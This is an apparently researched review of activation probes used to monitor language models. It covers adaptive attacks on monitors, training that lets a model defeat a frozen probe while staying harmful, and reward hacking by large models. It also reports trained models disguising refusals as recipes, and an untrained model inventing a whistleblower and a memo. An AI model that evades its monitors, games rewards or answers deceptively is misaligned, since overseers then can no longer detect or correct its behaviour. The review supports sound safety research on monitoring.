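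Defences other than probes can do much worse against adaptive attacks than on static benchmarks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that defences with low attack success rates on a static benchmark let through up to 50% of attacks in an adaptive test. The adaptive test used only 40 cases, chosen because they were vulnerable, while the static one used 420, so part of the difference comes from the choice of cases. But *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) describes repeated failures of this kind, for language models and in machine learning more generally.

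*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* reports similar evidence for a score based on activations. Using the score to choose between candidate answers raised the share that followed their instructions by 5.2 percentage points, but an adaptive attack removed the gain. The score came from the last token, so the result doesn't show how a maximum over tokens would have performed.

Kramár and colleagues tested every monitor on the same final set of red-team cases, although they call those cases adaptive. In earlier experiments, they told the attacking model which of its attempts had worked. This feedback generally helped no more than giving the model the same number of independent attempts, perhaps only because the model used it poorly. They say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and they cite work arguing that doing so may be impossible.

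Two other sources don't fill the gap. People paid to red-team Anthropic's production system could respond to what it blocked, but they tested the probe and the text classifier together, so the results can't show how well the probe's peaks held up. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) reported adaptive tests of a probe that reads the first tokens of a reply, but in November 2026 Mitra added a note saying that errors in the evaluation code leave the paper's experimental results unsupported.

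Comparing aggregation rules under adaptive attack would require fitting a separate attack to each of them (the maximum, the window averages and a rule that requires several passages), all at the same false-positive rate. The static results can't replace this comparison, because an attack that leaves one high peak favours the maximum, but an attacker who knew that the monitor used the maximum would have good reason to remove that peak.

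Developers can make such preparation harder by not relying on one fixed, public monitor. An attacker has an exact copy of such a monitor, and any attack that gets past the copy also gets past the original. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* proposes a family of monitors and a secret key that determines which one is in use. An attacker who knows the general method but not the key can prepare only against a similar monitor.

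## Whether training can flatten the peaks, and whether refitting the probe helps

Training a model to score low on a fixed probe can stop the probe from firing while leaving the harmful behaviour in place. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, this happened within 50 training steps. When the researchers kept refitting the probe to the changing model, harmful help from the model fell sharply, and a newly trained probe could still tell harmful text from harmless text.

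Most fine-tuning ignores the probe, however, and a model can also learn to misbehave when the probe plays no part in its training. The danger to the peaks differs between these cases. If training changes a token's activation from $x$ to $x + \delta$, a linear probe's score changes by

$$w \cdot \delta = \|w\|\,\|\delta\|\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the change and the probe's direction. In an activation of 8,192 numbers, a change in a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.01, so the score moves by only 1% of what a change of that size could cause. Training that penalises the score pushes the activations straight against $w$, and a much smaller change can then remove a peak. Ordinary fine-tuning falls somewhere in between, because its changes aren't random. Further training on biology, for example, might shift the activations of the very words that a bioweapons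 probe relies on.

### Old probes on a fine-tuned model

He and colleagues tested whether probes still work after fine-tuning that doesn't take them into account. They applied probes developed for the original models, without refitting, to models fine-tuned to converse in ciphers. The probes still reached an AUROC of about 98.85%. The paper's abstract gives the result as "over" 98.85% but its introduction gives it as "up to" 98.85%, so it is unclear whether this is the lowest result or the highest.

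A model can answer an enciphered request only if it recovers the meaning, and the reply depends on the request only through the model's activations. In the terms of information theory,

$$I(\text{request};\,\text{activations}) \ge I(\text{request};\,\text{reply})$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. If the reply gives specific instructions for what the user wanted, the activations must contain at least as much information about the request as those instructions do.

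This doesn't guarantee that a probe can find the information, because fine-tuning might move it to a new direction or spread it over many tokens. The result of He and colleagues goes further than the inequality by suggesting that the fine-tuned models still represented harmful intent roughly where the original models did. Perhaps it is easier for a model to learn to translate a cipher into representations it already uses than to build new ones.

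The peaks may still have moved. A model that has to decode a message first might represent its meaning a few tokens later than it would in plain text, and an AUROC for whole conversations wouldn't show that. AUROC would also stay the same if fine-tuning lowered every score by 3 points, but an alarm that depended on a peak 2 points above the threshold would no longer go off. A developer who reuses a probe on a fine-tuned model should at least recalibrate the threshold on harmless text processed by the new model.

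### A penalty on every token

*Alignment via Training Against Probes* examines the most direct threat to a probe, which is training that penalises its score. The researchers used probes as the only signal for making models less harmful or more honest. At each step the model wrote answers to a batch of prompts, the probes scored every token of those answers, and training adjusted the model to reduce

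$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\left(0,\; 1 + z_k(x_t)\right) + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$$

Here $T$ is the set of answer tokens, $K$ is the number of probes, and a score above 0 means that a probe classifies the token as harmful or dishonest. A token stops contributing once every probe scores it at −1 or lower. The second term penalises the model for drifting from its original behaviour on ordinary requests, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty.

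The penalty applies to all tokens, not only to peaks. Suppose a single probe scores an answer of 100 tokens, with 97 tokens at −2 and three peaks at 5. The probe part of the loss is 0.18. If all 100 tokens score −0.5 instead, it is 0.50, although no token would trigger an alarm. The penalty pushes every token above −1 down equally hard, however high its score, so a peak gets no stronger push than a token just above −1, even though its score has further to drop.

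If the probe loss reaches exactly zero, no token scores above −1, and a monitor that takes the maximum score fails, as does one that takes the mean. If the loss is only close to zero, one token can still have a high score. With 256 tokens and a loss of 0.01, that score could be almost 1.6.

### Frozen probes and refitted ones

The researchers compared three ways of handling the probes. Frozen probes stayed as they were before the model's training began. Updated probes continued learning from their current weights after every change to the model, and retrained probes started from scratch each time. Refitting used the same labelled examples as the original fit, but with activations from the current model.

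For harmfulness, they trained Mistral 7B, which had never learned to refuse requests, and a version of Llama 3 8B whose refusals they had removed. They trained the probes on 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers from BeaverTails, a public dataset, and gave every token the label of its whole answer. Some runs used one linear probe, while others used 16 probes that could learn curved boundaries and counted a token as harmful if any of the 16 classified it that way.

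The table shows harmfulness scores for the answers to 40 test requests. A language model assigned them on the StrongREJECT scale, which runs from 0 (no harmful help) to 1. DPO (direct preference optimisation) is a common way to train a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, here 750 pairs.

| Training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B without refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| One linear probe, frozen | 0.61 | 0.53 |
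| One linear probe, updated | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| One linear probe, retrained | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 16 probes, frozen | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 16 probes, updated | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 16 probes, retrained | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| DPO | 0.15 | 0.52 |

Refitting the probe made a large difference in every comparison. It is less clear whether updating the probe or retraining it works better, because the better choice for Llama depended on the number of probes, and the measurements are noisy. The Llama model trained with 16 updated probes scored 0.05 in one evaluation and 0.13 when the researchers repeated it on the same 40 requests.

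With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero while the models kept giving harmful answers. The scores of harmful and harmless answers fell together, until the average harmful answer crossed to the harmless side of the fixed boundary. The two groups remained separable, so the models had mostly shifted their activations without removing the difference between the groups.

A lower threshold might therefore have restored much of the frozen probe's usefulness without refitting. The paper reports AUROC only for newly fitted probes, so it is unknown how much of the loss a new threshold would recover. A lower threshold would help less if the peaks of harmful answers had fallen further than those of harmless ones.

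The updated and retrained probes turned by up to about 90° from their original direction, almost as far from it as a random direction would be. A developer who trains a model this way can't expect the original probe to work in deployment.

### Honesty and general ability

The honesty experiment used Qwen3-14B, a model that reasons in text before answering. The researchers measured how often its answers under pressure were consistent with its answers when asked plainly. One prompt demanded an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, and the original model invented whistleblowers and a declassified memo. After training, the model objected that the fossil evidence was overwhelming.

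The share of honest answers rose from 47% to 63% with one linear probe, 70% with 16 non-linear ones and 75% with several linear ones. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers picked the best version of each model using the same 100 prompts they report results on. The honesty experiments used only updated probes, so the evidence that frozen probes fail comes from the harmfulness experiments alone.

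The models lost little general ability during training. For Llama with 16 updated probes, accuracy went from 61% to 62% on general knowledge, from 50% to 56% on school mathematics and from 58% to 51% on following instructions. The mathematics and instruction tests had only 100 questions each, so changes of this size may be due to chance. The researchers had also chosen among versions that kept at least 95% of their original ability.

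### Recipes instead of refusals

The models trained for harmlessness hardly ever refused. Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of the answers from the selected models with updated probes. When a user asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, Llama explained that a "bomb" is a particularly delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas.

The loss explains much of this. It rewards low scores on the answer's tokens but gives the model no examples of good answers, and neither model was very likely to refuse at the start. The model can keep the scores low by writing about dinner or by writing nonsense. Nonsense was common, particularly on Mistral. For example, a request for a strategy for posting fake Amazon reviews produced little more than a list of numbers.

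A recipe protects against harm about as well as a refusal, but it is a worse answer because the user doesn't learn that the model has declined. Sometimes the model presented a program as the dangerous tool the user had asked for, but left out everything that would make it work. Training against harmfulness may therefore have made these models a little less honest, and the harmfulness probe wouldn't detect that change.

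The recipes also make it harder to judge the monitor. A low score is correct for a fajita recipe, even though the user wanted a bomb. The loss covered only answer tokens, so the user's message might still produce a peak. But the changed weights also affect the activations in that message, and the researchers did not report its scores.

The improvement was also easy to undo by accident. After fine-tuning on 400 ordinary, harmless conversations, the Llama model trained with 16 updated probes rose from 0.09 to 0.83 on the harmfulness scale. The standard Llama 3 8B, with its original safety training, rose only from 0.11 to 0.12. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the later fine-tuning overrode a small change to a model that was still harmful underneath. The experiment measured only the model's behaviour, so it doesn't show whether the probe's alarms return when the harmful behaviour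 does.

### What a new probe can still detect

To check whether they could still monitor the models after training, the researchers trained new linear probes on them. Depending on which kind of probe had guided the training, the AUROC for harmfulness went from 88% to 87% or 85% on Mistral, and from 89% to 90% or 87% on Llama. For dishonesty it stayed at 98–99%. New probes did about equally well on the models trained against frozen probes. On other text datasets, the largest drop was six percentage points.

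A three-point drop in AUROC can matter more than it seems. If the scores of harmful and harmless texts follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 88% means detecting about 25% of harmful texts at a false-positive rate of 1%, while 85% means detecting about 19%. The harmfulness probes were too weak for a public service even before the training, so these results show that a mediocre monitor remained about as good as before.

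The main test also used existing answers from BeaverTails, not answers written by the trained models. A new probe could recognise harmful text that someone else wrote, but this doesn't establish that it would notice if the trained model itself found a way to do harm while its activations looked harmless.

In the paper's one example of what happened to a peak, a new probe scored the tokens of a harmless dessert recipe that a trained Llama model had written in answer to a harmful request. The average score was 0.37, which the researchers describe as benign, but the word "bomb" got the highest scores. They conclude that the harmful concept remains detectable even though the output is harmless.

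This example is less reassuring for a peak-based monitor. A peak on "bomb" in a recipe is useful if the monitor is supposed to flag harmful requests, but if it is supposed to flag harmful answers, the peak is a false alarm, like the one for the novelist's "Neo-Ebola". One recipe is also too little evidence to tell whether peaks generally survive this kind of training.

Average scores can't show whether training flattened the peaks either. Suppose 95 tokens of a text score 0 and five score 8, so the mean is 0.4. If training lowers every score by 0.4, the mean falls to 0 but the peaks fall only to 7.6. If training instead lowers only the five peaks to 0, the mean and the maximum both fall to 0. The usual measurements in this research are AUROC, average scores and probe loss, and none of them reliably distinguishes these two outcomes. Counting the tokens above the threshold before and after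 training would distinguish them.

### Should developers train on probe scores at all?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, called this kind of training "the most forbidden technique" in a 2025 essay. *Alignment via Training Against Probes* cites the essay for the view that developers should never use interpretability signals (measurements of a model's internal workings) in training. The worry is that a model may learn to evade the tools developers use to check it, without behaving any better. Developers would then see low scores and have no independent way to tell whether the model had improved or was evading the probe.

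The frozen-probe results are a clear example of this failure, because a developer who watched only the probe loss would have concluded that the training had succeeded. But the results also count against an absolute ban, because models trained against updated probes behaved better, and new probes could still detect the property. The researchers agree with Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who argued in 2026 that both the benefits and the risks deserve more experiments.

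Much of the objection remains unanswered. The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters, and training lasted 30 to 50 steps with a penalty for drifting from the original behaviour. Commercial developers train larger models for far longer, and the researchers do not establish what would happen under stronger optimisation. They also cite earlier experiments by Cundy and Gleave (2025) and by Taufeeque and colleagues (2026), in which training with probe-based feedback could teach models to evade detection instead of behaving better. The outcome depended on the quality of the detector, the training algorithm and how strongly training held the model to its original behaviour.

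Refitting also requires labelled examples of the behaviour. These are easy to get for harmful requests, since people can read an answer and judge it, but much harder to get for a model that conceals its aims, which is where a check on the model's internals would be most valuable. If a new way of misbehaving isn't in the labelled data, refitting doesn't train the probe to detect it.

One compromise is to train on some signals and keep others out of training. In the AISI report *Loss of Oversight* (2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues recommend preserving ways of overseeing models by design. In a summary of the report, Taylor says developers should keep the most informative and fragile sources of evidence out of training, and that these should be unlikely to fail for the same reasons as the sources used in training. A text classifier, or a probe for a different property, meets that standard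 better than a second linear probe on the same layer.

### Learning to cheat with no pressure on the probe

A model can also learn bad behaviour when training doesn't penalise the probe's score. The most common example is reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward in training without doing what the developer wanted, for instance by finding the answer key to a test. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports reward hacking in 50–96% of attempts by three large open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three sets of tasks for AI agents. Its definition seems broad, since the examples include reasoning about hidden tests and copying a remembered solution.

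Goodfire's researchers found a direction in the models' activations that accompanies reward hacking. They took simple, artificial code examples and calculated the difference between two averages:

$$w = \bar{x}_{\text{hacking}} - \bar{x}_{\text{honest}}$$

To see what the direction represents, they searched internet text for the passages that activated it most strongly. One passage described manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests, and another described a program that hid information in an image to cheat. According to Goodfire, the resulting probes detect reward hacking missed by monitors that read the model's written reasoning, and they generalize well beyond their training data.

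The search for the strongest passages tests extreme scores, and its results fit Goldberg and colleagues' claim that such scores are reliable, but it provides little evidence about middling scores. A direction provides only token scores, and Goodfire's description of the signal doesn't specify how a monitor should combine them. The choice matters a great deal because the record of an agent's work can run to millions of tokens, and an average over that many can easily miss a short passage. Goodfire sells monitoring tools, so independent tests would be especially useful.

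Reward hacking should be less likely to erase the signal than training against the probe, since no penalty pushes the probe's scores down, but it could still weaken the signal. A model rewarded thousands of times for exploiting tests might come to represent this as a normal way to solve a task. A probe for cheating or deception would then have less to detect.

The way developers respond to alarms can again push the model to evade the probe, even if the probe's score never enters the loss. Suppose 60 of 100 attempts involve reward hacking and a probe flags 54 of these, with no false alarms. If the developer discards the flagged attempts and trains on the other 46, the training data still includes the 6 hacks the probe missed. Repeating this teaches the model to hack in ways that score low. Goodfire also proposes using alarms to find and repair faulty tasks before training continues. This is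 safer because it removes the opportunity to cheat instead of selecting for hacks that the probe can't detect.

A probe may also be unnecessary for simple hacks. The online post *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes an experiment on hacks that a program can recognise from the output. The hacks that emerged in training were often simple and obvious, and the subtle ones, for which a probe would be most useful, almost never appeared. A high detection rate on obvious hacks is therefore weak evidence that a probe would find hidden ones. The post doesn't contradict Goodfire's results, which come from large models on long and complicated tasks.

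### Will activations remain readable?

Taylor and colleagues interviewed 25 experts and concluded that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode unless developers intervene. They consider methods that read a model's internals a promising backstop. They think linear probes are ready for some practical uses, but that the methods as a group are not mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. Their forecast draws on interviews, existing research and the institute's own analysis, and it doesn't estimate how quickly a probe's accuracy would fall.

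*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that oversight is getting harder. In tests of new models before release, many of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. But the study mainly concerns language models that check an agent's actions and written reasoning. If that reasoning becomes less informative, developers will depend more on activation monitors, whether or not those monitors have improved.

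Activation monitors work because models happen to represent many concepts in an interpretable form. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* warns that this may not last as developers change how they build models, and that some losses could go unnoticed because few developers routinely track such properties. Taylor suggests measuring whether concepts shift during training and whether this makes it harder to fit new probes afterwards. For a peak-based monitor, those measurements would have to include the highest token scores as well as the averages, because a concept can remain easy to read on average after the scores of the few tokens that used to trigger the alarm have dropped below the threshold.
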